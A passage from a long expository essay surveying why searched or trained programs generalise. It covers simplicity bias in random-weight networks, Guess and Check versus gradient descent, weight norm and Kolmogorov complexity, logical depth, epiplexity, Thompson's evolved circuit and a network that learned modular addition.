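*Automatic programming, an example*, a post on LessWrong, includes a small program that shows the difference between text and behaviour. A search looked for code that could predict how long each of nine planets (including Pluto) takes to orbit the Sun from its smallest and largest distances. It edited the code at random and kept each edit that did not increase the errors, with a penalty for extra lines. After several hours it had produced a 12-line program in which the variable "aphelion", the astronomers' word for a planet's largest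 distance from the Sun, held a series of unrelated quantities. The program doubled a number twice, then divided it by 4,096. It also combined two of the results with the number 12 by operations on individual bits, which have no astronomical meaning.

One reader, a professional programmer, called the code unreadable. Other readers rewrote it step by step. Without the bit operations and rounding, the code adds the two distances (in thousands of kilometres), divides the sum by 1,024, subtracts a twelfth of the result, raises what remains to the power 3/2 and divides by 12. This gives 365 days for the Earth and 88 for Mercury. The formula is Kepler's third law, under which the orbital period is proportional to the 3/2 power of the average of the two distances.

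So the search had found a real law from nine examples, but its program was still messy. The bit operations probably helped it fit Mercury, the planet most sensitive to them. The post reports errors of about 1 to 3 per cent for six asteroids and Halley's comet, which the search hadn't used, but one commenter couldn't reproduce the reported errors with an ordinary C compiler. The rewritten formula is better evidence than those percentages, because anyone can check it. It also shows that a person can sometimes work out what a program does even when its text is disorderly, although 12 lines are much easier to untangle than Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on physical details of the chip.

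### Swarms with and without evolution

All these results leave open how much of the order comes from selection. In *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, a preprint not yet peer reviewed, Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026) compared evolved programs with ones that had not evolved. They simulated swarms of 100 agents moving on a flat surface. Each agent steered with a small neural network that had eight hidden units and received the relative positions of the agent's nearest neighbours. Every 300 steps, agents that had stayed close to their neighbours were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring replaced the least successful agents.

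They ran 3,024 simulations with different fields of view, turning speeds, numbers of neighbours and amounts of noise. For each swarm they measured how well neighbouring agents lined up, how far the networks' steering departed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and how complex the hidden units' activity was. The complexity measure is zero both when the activity is always the same and when every pattern of activity is equally common.

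In the 2,262 swarms that weren't disordered, better-aligned swarms tended to have simpler steering (a correlation of −0.81 between alignment and departure from a weighted sum) and more complex hidden activity (a correlation of 0.66). The hidden activity was also more complex where the neighbours' directions formed a more complex pattern. At first sight, this fits Mayer's expectation that the programs' internal order would reflect their surroundings.

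In the unevolved networks, the link between hidden activity and the surroundings collapsed, so it depended on selection. The link between simple steering and alignment remained, because networks with random settings also produced better-aligned swarms if their steering happened to be close to a weighted sum. Someone who studied only the evolved swarms could have attributed both links to evolution.

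The comparison concerns how the properties vary together, not how common they are, so simple steering could still be more common in evolved networks. Giardini and colleagues think selection did favour it. They also point out that they can't tell whether the networks shaped the swarms or the swarms shaped the networks. An agent's environment consists mostly of other agents, whose networks are evolving at the same time, so the environment is partly a product of the search.

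## Networks with randomly drawn weights (2018 to 2026)

Neural networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the filter fixed and change only the search. The program is a list of weights, and the filter is a set of training examples the network must get right. The simplest search, Guess and Check, draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the examples, and starts again if the network makes a mistake. Gradient descent also starts from random weights, but then repeatedly uses the slope of the error to move them in the direction that reduces the error fastest, so its search is directed. If both methods produce networks that do equally well on new cases, random weights and the filter are enough for generalisation, and the slope contributes nothing to it.

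The filter alone can't explain why a network usually finds a pattern when there is one, because a network can pass the filter without finding any pattern. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels. Standard networks still learned almost all the labels, although there was no pattern to find. With the true labels, the same networks also did well on new images.

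### What random weights compute

A tiny network shows how random weights can favour some behaviours. It has two yes/no inputs, x and y, coded as 1 and 0, and two hidden units. Each hidden unit adds or subtracts each input, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network then adds or subtracts the outputs of the two units and answers "yes" if the total is above 0. It has six weights, each 1 or −1, so there are 64 settings. If both inputs are "no", the answer is always "no", which leaves eight possible tables:

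| Behaviour | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always no | 35 |
| x or y | 9 |
| x but not y | 7 |
| y but not x | 7 |
| Exactly one of x and y | 2 |
| Copy x | 2 |
| Copy y | 2 |
| x and y | 0 |

Suppose the right answer is "x or y", and the filter tests only the two cases in which exactly one input is "yes". Eleven settings pass, of which nine compute "x or y" and two compute "exactly one". When both inputs are "yes", a setting that passes Guess and Check therefore has a 9/11 (82 per cent) chance of being right, whereas an even draw from the tables would be right half the time. If the right answer were "exactly one", the setting's chance would be only 18 per cent. Some simple behaviours are also rare in this network, since few settings copy x and none computes "x and y".

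In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez studied this kind of bias in larger networks with Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, who had also worked on the simplicity bias of RNA folding. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis found that random weights produce some functions many orders of magnitude more often than others, and that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

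In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues, including Valle-Pérez and Louis, changed the strength of networks' bias towards simple functions. They moved the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Pakman and colleagues report that this weakened the bias and made generalisation worse. The result supports James's view that the search's own bias matters, because the change affected the prior over programs but not the environment.

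The preference depends on the network's design. Damien Teney and colleagues trace it to the commonly used ReLU units. Like the hidden units above, these output positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with 0. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the Teney group's finding that ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but less suitable for other tasks, such as learning from tables of data.

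### Do good networks fill more of the space?

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues argued that networks generalise mainly because of their design, with gradient descent playing a secondary part. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weight settings that get every training example right, those that generalise well fill far more of the space of possible weights than those that don't. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues note that this is equivalent to saying that Guess and Check, which draws weights at random until the network fits the training examples, generalises well. Chiang and colleagues had reported that it generalised about as well as gradient descent.

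Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to gradient descent's starting weights. They used gradient descent and Guess and Check to produce 2,000 networks each that correctly sorted 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. With the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images, and Guess and Check averaged 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

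Chiang and colleagues had drawn each starting weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, which made the weights large enough that the network's outputs were large too. As soon as such a network classifies the examples correctly, its error and the slope of that error are both close to zero. Gradient descent then nearly stops, even if some examples are only just on the right side of the boundary. The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because doubling all the weights in a layer of these networks doubles the final outputs without changing which one is largest.

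Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fitted every training example, but gradient descent improved almost all of them on new images. The better networks must therefore fill only a small part of the space of networks that fit the training examples.

Adding units to each layer, which makes a network wider, improved generalisation with gradient descent but not with Guess and Check. Adding layers worsened generalisation with Guess and Check, and either worsened it or left it unchanged with gradient descent. So in these experiments, the benefit of width came from gradient descent and the harm from depth came from the networks' design. But the training sets had at most 32 examples, because the number of tries Guess and Check needs rises exponentially with the number of examples. A program that answered at random would fit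 32 yes/no examples only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

### Width and depth in a simpler problem

Alexander and colleagues studied a problem simple enough for proofs, in which the task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries and they took only 15 measurements, so infinitely many tables fitted. The hidden table had the same pattern as a multiplication table, with each entry the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. Mathematicians call such a table a rank-one matrix. The network is a chain of weight matrices. In the simplest version, the program multiplies them together to produce its answer.

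Alexander and colleagues proved that as the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than chance at recovering what the measurements leave open. The entries in a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the measurements gives no information about the rest. The even-handed search in the sixteen-row example failed for the same reason. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent succeeds in a two-layer version of the problem if the starting weights are small enough and the measurements are suitable. Alexander and colleagues believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check generalises worse than gradient descent.

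Depth has the opposite effect. If each layer stretches one direction 1.5 times as much as another, ten layers stretch it about 58 times as much, so that direction dominates the product. A product of many random matrices is therefore usually close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that when the hidden matrix has rank one, the chance that Guess and Check fits the measurements but gets the rest of the matrix wrong shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of layers.

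The second theorem assumes that the hidden matrix has low rank, the pattern that deep products favour. It illustrates a prior that suits its environment, but it gives no guarantee for hidden matrices of higher rank. Neither theorem covers the ReLU networks that Peleg and Hein trained on images, so the proofs don't contradict their finding that depth was harmful.

### Counting networks instead of drawing them

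*High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2026) supported the volume hypothesis with a method borrowed from molecular physics. In many of its tests, the most common kind of network that fitted the data generalised at least as well as carefully trained networks. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the paper's results differed from Peleg and Hein's because its tests used much more training data, so they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images.

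Guess and Check would never finish with 600 images in ten categories, so researchers estimated what it would find. They used networks in which each weight is either 1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so the number of possible settings has 22,866 digits. They estimated how many settings produce each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy. Physicists call this distribution a density of states.

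Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, walks through the settings at random, flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate of how common each combination of accuracies is, and raises the estimate for the current combination at every step. It accepts a move to a combination with a higher estimate with a probability equal to the old estimate divided by the new one, so it accepts a move to a combination estimated to be a thousand times as common only one time in a thousand. When the estimates are right, the walk visits rare and common combinations equally often. Each time the visits become roughly even, the algorithm starts raising the estimates by smaller amounts. The longest run took 645 hours.

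Most of the networks that fitted every training image had nearly the same test accuracy, so Guess and Check would almost certainly reach that accuracy. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of Guess and Check, then of gradient descent on all the training images at once, then of gradient descent on small batches of them. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

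| Images | Network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST | Deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST | Wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
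| Fashion-MNIST | Deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Guess and Check draws weights blindly and filters the resulting networks. Even with 30 examples, the networks it keeps are right more often than the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten categories, so they have learned something. Gradient descent does better in every case, but its advantage generally shrinks as the number of examples grows. When it uses all the images at once, its average lead falls from 26.8 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600.

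Gradient descent's lead fell mostly between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, the full version's lead grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper network on MNIST, and the small-batch version's lead grew slightly in three of the six cases. These exceptions may be noise, since gradient descent's accuracy varied by several points between runs.

The conclusion also depends on how we measure gradient descent's advantage. With 30 MNIST examples, the base network made 58 per cent as many errors after full gradient descent as it would with Guess and Check, and with 600 it made 46 per cent as many. By this measure, the advantage grew for all three networks on MNIST but shrank for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The results make it plausible that the amount of data explains the earlier disagreement, but they don't show that the two methods would eventually become equally good.

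Pakman and colleagues regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. Whether a network generalises well also depends on the environment, so the training set and the space of weights together don't determine it. In the tiny network above, the nine settings for "x or y" outnumber the two for "exactly one" in both environments, but the nine generalise well only in the environment where "x or y" is the right answer.

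For larger networks, even estimates are difficult. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like the trained version of Pythia 31M, a small language model. Their method tends to underestimate such chances, and other networks might perform equally well while behaving differently. Even so, the budget argument makes it very unlikely that blind drawing could ever produce such a model.

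Scherlis and Belrose doubt that gradient descent picks networks exactly in proportion to their volume in weight space. They find it more realistic that this proportion holds roughly between large regions of the space, but not between points within a region. In their experiments, networks that fitted the training data but generalised badly were in smaller regions, as expected if this weaker claim is true.

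### Small weights and short programs

Another possible source of simplicity is weight decay, a common training technique that keeps weights small. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves that in one kind of network, the minimum size of the weights needed to compute a function is closely related to the length of the shortest program for it.

The theorem is about looped transformers. A transformer is the type of network used in most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Its workspace grows at each step, so it can run any program. Every weight must be a whole multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum. The size of the weights, or weight norm, is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to a fixed power p of at least 1. For a function f, as K(f) grows without limit,

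smallest norm / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where ≈ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

The logarithm comes from the bits needed to record the positions of the non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ^p to the norm, and its value takes only a few bits to record. But it can connect any of many pairs of units, so its position takes more bits to record as the network grows. If S weights are non-zero, a program that describes the network needs about log2 S bits for each position, or S × log2 S bits in total. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and adds a small circuit that reads and runs them.

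The fixed step also means that small weights cannot store extra bits in their digits, as they could in the experiments of Abudy and colleagues. The norm therefore acts much like a count of connections.

The formula describes a limit and can be far off for programs of ordinary size. For a program of a million bits, it gives about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in the proof would use about 375,000 just to store the program. The theorem also concerns only the best possible weights and doesn't show that training with weight decay finds them.

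The proven link with Kolmogorov complexity does not show that random weights favour short programs. Musat considers a search that draws every weight independently from the same distribution as the network grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost every network never outputs anything. It remains open whether the networks in the first case favour short programs in some other way. The link therefore depends on a penalty for large weights, which plays the same role as James's preference for short programs.

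### Which pattern a network learns

A regular environment usually has more than one pattern, and a preference for short programs can favour the wrong one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use Rissanen's two-part code to predict which pattern a network will learn. The total length is

L(p) + N × (extra bits per example),

where L(p) is the length of program p and N is the number of training examples. The extra bits measure how much worse p predicts than the best possible program.

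One of their examples is sorting photographs of birds into water birds and land birds. A program can look at the background, since most water birds in the photographs are on water, or it can look at the bird. It can also work out which of several sources a photograph comes from and adjust its answer to that source. With made-up numbers, the three programs might compare as follows:

| Program uses | Length in bits | Extra bits per photograph | Shortest total for |
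|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | Fewer than 2,000 photographs |
| Bird | 600 | 0.25 | 2,000 to 9,600 photographs |
| Everything, including the source | 3,000 | 0 | More than 9,600 photographs |

With little data, a shortcut that fails on a photo of a duck on grass gets the best total. With more data, describing the bird itself improves the total. Still more data can make the program less reliable on photos from other sources, because the total then improves by learning details that hold only for the sources in the training set. A preference for short programs therefore does harm at first, by favouring the shortcut, but later protects against relying on the source.

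Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an unreliable shortcut, and a small watermark gave a more complicated clue to the source. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between features in the way the two-part code predicted.

They estimated each program's length with a method like the one in which Alice sends labels to Bob, where a program counts as short if a network learns it from few examples. "Simple" therefore partly means "easy for this network to learn", which makes the agreement less surprising. The experiment still qualifies Mayer's argument. A program that passes the filter may well reflect a real regularity in its training data, but which regularity it reflects can depend on the amount of data, and that regularity may disappear when conditions change.

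### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether simplicity explains any of this. Many recent accounts hold that networks generalise because training selects a simple network from all those that fit the data. The classical theorems instead concern the range of programs the search could have chosen from. Under the Occam bound, a short list of complicated programs gets the same guarantee as a short list of simple ones.

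The recent accounts instead define simplicity as a property of a single network, such as small weights or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects such a property to generalisation the way the classical theorems do for classes of programs. Whether a single program counts as simple also depends on the language it is written in. They think calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the environment look like an established principle.

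They add that the classical theorems can't fill the gap when labels are noisy. Suppose a random tenth of all yes/no labels are wrong. A network that fits every training label makes no training errors, but it will disagree with at least a tenth of new labels. No amount of data can bring the two error rates together, so no useful general bound on their difference exists.

Guess and Check is a good test of this objection because it has a guarantee. Pakman and colleagues summarise the argument for it, developed by Yakir Berchenko and by Gon Buzaglo and colleagues. If a random draw produces the right function with probability p, the search needs at most about 1/p draws on average to find a network that fits. The search is therefore effectively choosing from about 1/p programs, however many weights the network has, so −log2 p replaces description length in the Occam bound.

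The guarantee disappears when the labels are random. There are 2^n ways to give yes/no labels to n examples, and each random network fits exactly one of them. The average chance that a random network fits random labels is therefore 2^(−n), so the search typically has to try so many networks that passing n tests is no evidence that a network will label new examples correctly. The same design can effectively choose among few networks when the labels are regular and among an enormous number when they are random. Zhang and colleagues' experiment rules out a single small class of networks for both cases, but not this kind of guarantee.

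The guarantee doesn't depend on simplicity. If random weights often produced a complicated function, the guarantee would apply to it in the same way. Simplicity matters only because random weights in ordinary networks tend to produce simple functions, and because such functions often fit real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a similar point about other bounds for single networks, which are tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. They rightly say that this requires an assumption about the environment.

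But we need to assume that the environment is simple only to predict or explain a quick success. Once a search has succeeded within a limit fixed in advance, the guarantee follows from the observed number of draws without that assumption.

The argument doesn't extend easily to the networks people use. The weighted version of the Occam bound applies to a network found by any method, but the guarantee weakens as the network's prior probability falls. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of this probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, which only a very large training set could outweigh. The bound also can't explain why gradient descent does better than Guess and Check on the same examples, since both methods use the same network design and the networks they find meet the same training criterion.

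## Programs that work but show no readable structure (1996 to 2026)

Even if a program is guaranteed to work on new cases, people may not be able to understand how it works. Some working programs look disordered. They might have an order that nobody has had the time or tools to find, or they might have none. James worried about short programs that expand into a big ball of mud. Cryptographers deliberately write short programs with disorderly output, so their methods show how much disorder a short program can produce.

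### Order that no fast observer can find

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks like coin flips. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove what such a sequence looks like to an observer who knows the method but not the seed.

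Suppose a secure generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, and would face only 256 bits of uncertainty. But a fast observer, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length, would face almost a million bits of uncertainty and find practically no pattern to learn. The proof assumes that secure generators exist.

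In Mayer's thought experiment, a short program A could write a program B whose text is regular without anyone being able to tell. Suppose B has ten useful instructions followed by 10,000 pseudorandom ones that never run. B's text is compressible by definition, because A is a short description of it. But someone who has only B would need to recover the seed that generated the pseudorandom instructions to compress it, and would probably think the text was mostly noise.

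It is harder for a program with disorderly behaviour to pass a filter. Suppose a generator answers yes/no questions in a different patternless way for each of about a million 20-bit seeds. With ten test cases, each seed has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so about 1,000 pass, and these get about half of all new cases right. Like the programs James imagined, they pass despite getting the structure wrong. With 100 test cases, the Occam bound all but rules out any such program passing.

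Clever compression can replace knowledge of the environment only when there are few tests. If a short program has passed many tests, any mess in it is almost certainly in its text or its parts. The exception is an environment whose answers come from the same generator as the program's, because there the patternless program is correct.

### Logical depth

James also suggested looking at running time. The physicist Charles Bennett had done this in 1988 with a measure called logical depth, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). Logical depth is the amount of computation needed to produce an object from a description close to the shortest one. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the object, and its running time as the length of the object's most plausible history. Kolmogorov complexity, by contrast, is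 highest for strings like a record of coin flips, which nobody would call organised.

Under his definition, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Suppose a string's shortest program has 100 bits and takes a billion steps, and every program that prints the string within a million steps has at least 400 bits. The string is then roughly a million steps deep, with about 300 bits of significance. Anyone who claims that it arose in fewer steps has to assume about 300 bits of detail without a reason for them.

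An object is deep only if producing it takes a long computation that has no shortcut. Random strings are shallow because a program that quotes one in full runs quickly, and no much shorter program can produce it. Repetitive strings are shallow because their short programs also run quickly. The output of a pseudorandom generator is shallow for the same reason, even though it looks like noise.

Bennett's measure obeys what he calls a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. In his example, a single bacterium can quickly fill a flask of sterile nutrient with a culture, but only because it already carries the results of a long history. By the same reasoning, a short search that starts from simple programs will rarely produce a deep one, unless the depth comes from its test cases.

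Bennett adds that if pseudorandom choices had replaced every chance event in the Earth's history, the complex objects on Earth would have very low Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as now. Depth therefore separates organisms from noise better than description length does. But it doesn't separate orderly programs from tangles, since a table of approximations that took years to derive and a tangle that took years to unfold can both be deep. Depth also can't be measured in general. One can prove with exponential effort that an object is deep, but one can't prove that it is shallow.

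### Charging for running time

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that Solomonoff's prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, so he included running time in the prior. Serious Science presents his alternative as a reasonable way to turn resource limits into probabilities. On that reading, the prior assumes that the environment that produced the data had limited time.

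Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, studied a version that weights each program by 2^(−length) divided by its number of steps. As in Kt, doubling the running time counts against a program as much as adding one bit to its length. They proved that this prior can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a fast method can estimate, but computing the prior takes doubly exponential time. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, rises from about 4 billion at n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6.

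James also worried that a penalty on time would eliminate good programs that derive approximations once and then reuse them. The table below uses made-up figures for three programs that give the same answers to show when the penalty would count against such a program. The last two columns show each program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its total steps, for a small and a large number of cases.

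| Program | Length in bits | Steps at the start | Steps per case | Total for 1,000 cases | Total for 10 million cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out every case from first principles | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 129.9 | 143.2 |
| Derives approximations once and reuses them | 110 | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 139.9 | 140.9 |
| Has the approximations written into its text | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 5,016.6 | 5,029.9 |

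The program that reuses its approximations has the lowest total once there are more than about 1.1 million cases. A mild penalty on time therefore doesn't rule out James's good program, as long as the penalty applies to the total over all cases and the program is used enough.

A strict deadline can instead select the longest program. If every case starts afresh with a limit of 10,000 steps, only the 5,000-bit program can produce an answer, and its text is full of numbers whose origin it no longer shows. In Mayer's arrangement, A could do the long derivation and write the results into B, and a deadline that applied only to B would not count that work.

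None of these penalties applies specifically to tangles. The total depends only on a program's length and running times, so a tangle that matches the second program in both has the same total. Pseudorandom generators are fast, so a time limit that excluded them would exclude many orderly programs too.

A time limit can even make a program harder to read. The post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* gives bogosort as an extreme example of a short but slow program. It shuffles a list at random until the list is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. The post contrasts such programs with neural networks, where training has to find the best settings for a computation of fixed size. It suggests the result may be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" instead of a compact method. In a reply, John Wentworth objected that general search methods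 needn't be as wasteful as trying every possibility. The post offers no measurements, but Finzi and colleagues have tested a related prediction.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues start from Rissanen's two-part code and add a time limit. Among all programs P that run within T steps, they choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log2(1/P(X)),

where P(X) is the probability that the program gives to the data X. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can use.

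Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every sequence. A repeating pattern has little of either. Pseudorandom sequences resemble coin flips on this measure if the seed is unknown. This depends on the average in the formula, because a program for one fixed sequence could include the seed and print the sequence quickly.

Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the same regret as in the example of Alice and Bob. The regret is high if a network keeps improving for a long time, which suggests that it has learned a lot of structure. Their more rigorous method typically gives values several times smaller, though the two methods usually rank data sets in a similar order.

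In one experiment, networks of the type used for language models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 updates. At each update, a cell changed according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three of the 256 possible rules gave very different results:

| Rule | What the cells do | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeat a simple pattern | Low | Low |
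| 30 | Look random | High | Low |
| 54 | Form a mixture of complex and partly predictable patterns | Medium | High |

The rules are equally short, so the length of the environment's law doesn't determine how much a limited observer has to learn about it.

Following Rule 30 directly takes only 3,072 cell updates (64 × 48), which is trivial for a computer. The networks failed because training didn't find a way to carry out 48 steps in one pass, although they learned the rule perfectly when there were only eight. OMNIS found a short program for Rule 30's middle column. The measured epiplexity therefore depends on the kind of program and the search method as well as the time available.

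Finzi and colleagues then compared two networks on Rule 54. The first had to predict the final row directly, while the second could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the first network did better. Finzi and colleagues think this network learned which objects move through the row and what happens when they collide, which takes longer to describe than the rule itself. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the second network suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

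A limit on time seems to have led to a longer program, but not necessarily to a ball of mud. Moving objects and their collisions are real regularities of the environment, even though they don't appear in the rule. They are much like the higher-level approximations that James wanted a good program to have. Finzi and colleagues expect the sudden drop to be uncommon with natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

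Structure learned in this way can be useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written in two orders. One put the moves before the final position, which follows from them by simple bookkeeping. The other put the final position first, so the network had to work out how the players could have reached it. The second order had higher epiplexity. After further training, networks that had learned from it solved chess puzzles about as well as networks that had learned from the first, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

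Epiplexity measures the amount of usable structure, in bits. It doesn't measure whether a program's parts match anything or whether a person could read them. It also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can fall sharply if the observer receives the simulator's code. The theorems prove only that, for some data, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is only about 20 for a million bits. The evidence for large amounts of structure therefore comes from the trained networks.

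### A circuit that used its chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex reported a circuit that he had evolved on a real chip. He describes the experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small cells whose functions and connections a user can set. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, as Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) explains. Thompson loaded each candidate onto the chip and scored how well it worked there. After thousands of generations, he had a circuit that could do the task without a clock or any external components.

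A designer would normally use a clock to time the signal. The evolved circuit had no clock, only 10 by 10 cells whose parts react far faster than either signal changes. To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance suffered. Many were unnecessary, but some mattered even though no wired path led from them to the working part of the circuit. They must have affected it through some physical property of the chip that the wiring diagram leaves out.

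So a complete and correct wiring diagram wasn't enough to explain how the circuit worked. The circuit could still have had structure, and Thompson credited it with "a richer structure and dynamics" than conventional design methods produce. His search could use any physical effect that improved the score, whereas a designer usually works with a simplified model in which cells affect each other only through wires.

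Mayer's argument applies to this circuit, though probably not in the way he had in mind. The filter tested every candidate on the same chip, so that chip's physical quirks were a constant part of the environment, even though they had nothing to do with distinguishing tones. The search could not separate the regularities of the task from those of the equipment, and it used both. Schmidhuber's four-number program similarly relied on the accident that its writing instruction had the code 1.

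A filter that tests circuits on only one chip can't reject those that would fail on another, just as the filter in the sixteen-row example couldn't reject programs that failed on the untested rows. Testing each candidate on several chips would make quirks that differ between chips less useful, but the search could still produce circuits that depend on whatever the chips had in common.

### Wolfram's view of evolved programs

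Stephen Wolfram has a more general explanation for working programs that look undesigned. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he argued that evolution can't usually find the best solution to a complicated problem. Random changes can find an answer quickly when the requirements are simple, but otherwise the search may take an astronomical number of steps, even if the best solution is simple. He thought the roughly trillion generations since life began were far too few. On this view, most features of organisms are solutions that were "fairly easy to find" and not bad enough to be fatal.

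Wolfram also suspected that important new features come from short programs picked at random, and that selection removes the disastrous programs but doesn't build up the rest. If so, organisms should look much like the typical output of simple programs, which can be very intricate. He accepted that selection would smooth and simplify some aspects. On this view, an organism's order comes mostly from what short programs tend to do and only slightly from selection.

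In the biomorph simulations, a population settled on a common figure before a fitter but rarer one appeared, which supports the part about solutions that are easy to find. In the Avida experiments, EQU evolved only when simpler functions also earned rewards, which is evidence against the claim that selection doesn't accumulate. The number of generations doesn't settle the question, because search time also depends on the coupling width, which Wolfram didn't estimate for real organisms.

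Wolfram returned to evolution in 2024 with the Wolfram Institute's model, which favors rules whose patterns last longer. Many of the evolved patterns are intricate, and Wolfram sees no way to explain their lifetimes that is much shorter than running the rules. He calls this computational irreducibility. Yet each pattern comes entirely from a small table of outcomes, so it has a short description and is highly regular in that sense.

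A person can follow every step of such a rule and still be unable to predict what it will do. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives another example, the 3n+1 procedure, which repeatedly halves a number if it is even and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 27, the procedure climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1, and nobody has proved that every starting number gets there. The post suggests that a network nobody can read might be more predictable than a program like this. A preference for short programs doesn't guarantee that people can follow the resulting program or predict its behavior.

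### Algorithms recovered from networks

Researchers have sometimes found clear methods inside networks that looked like a mass of numbers. The 2026 post *Deep learning as program synthesis* collects such cases to support the view that training searches for simple programs made of parts. Its main example is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

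The network soon got all the training pairs right, but did no better than chance on the others. Researchers kept training it, and much later its performance on the other pairs rose to nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. At about the same time, an orderly pattern appeared in its weights.

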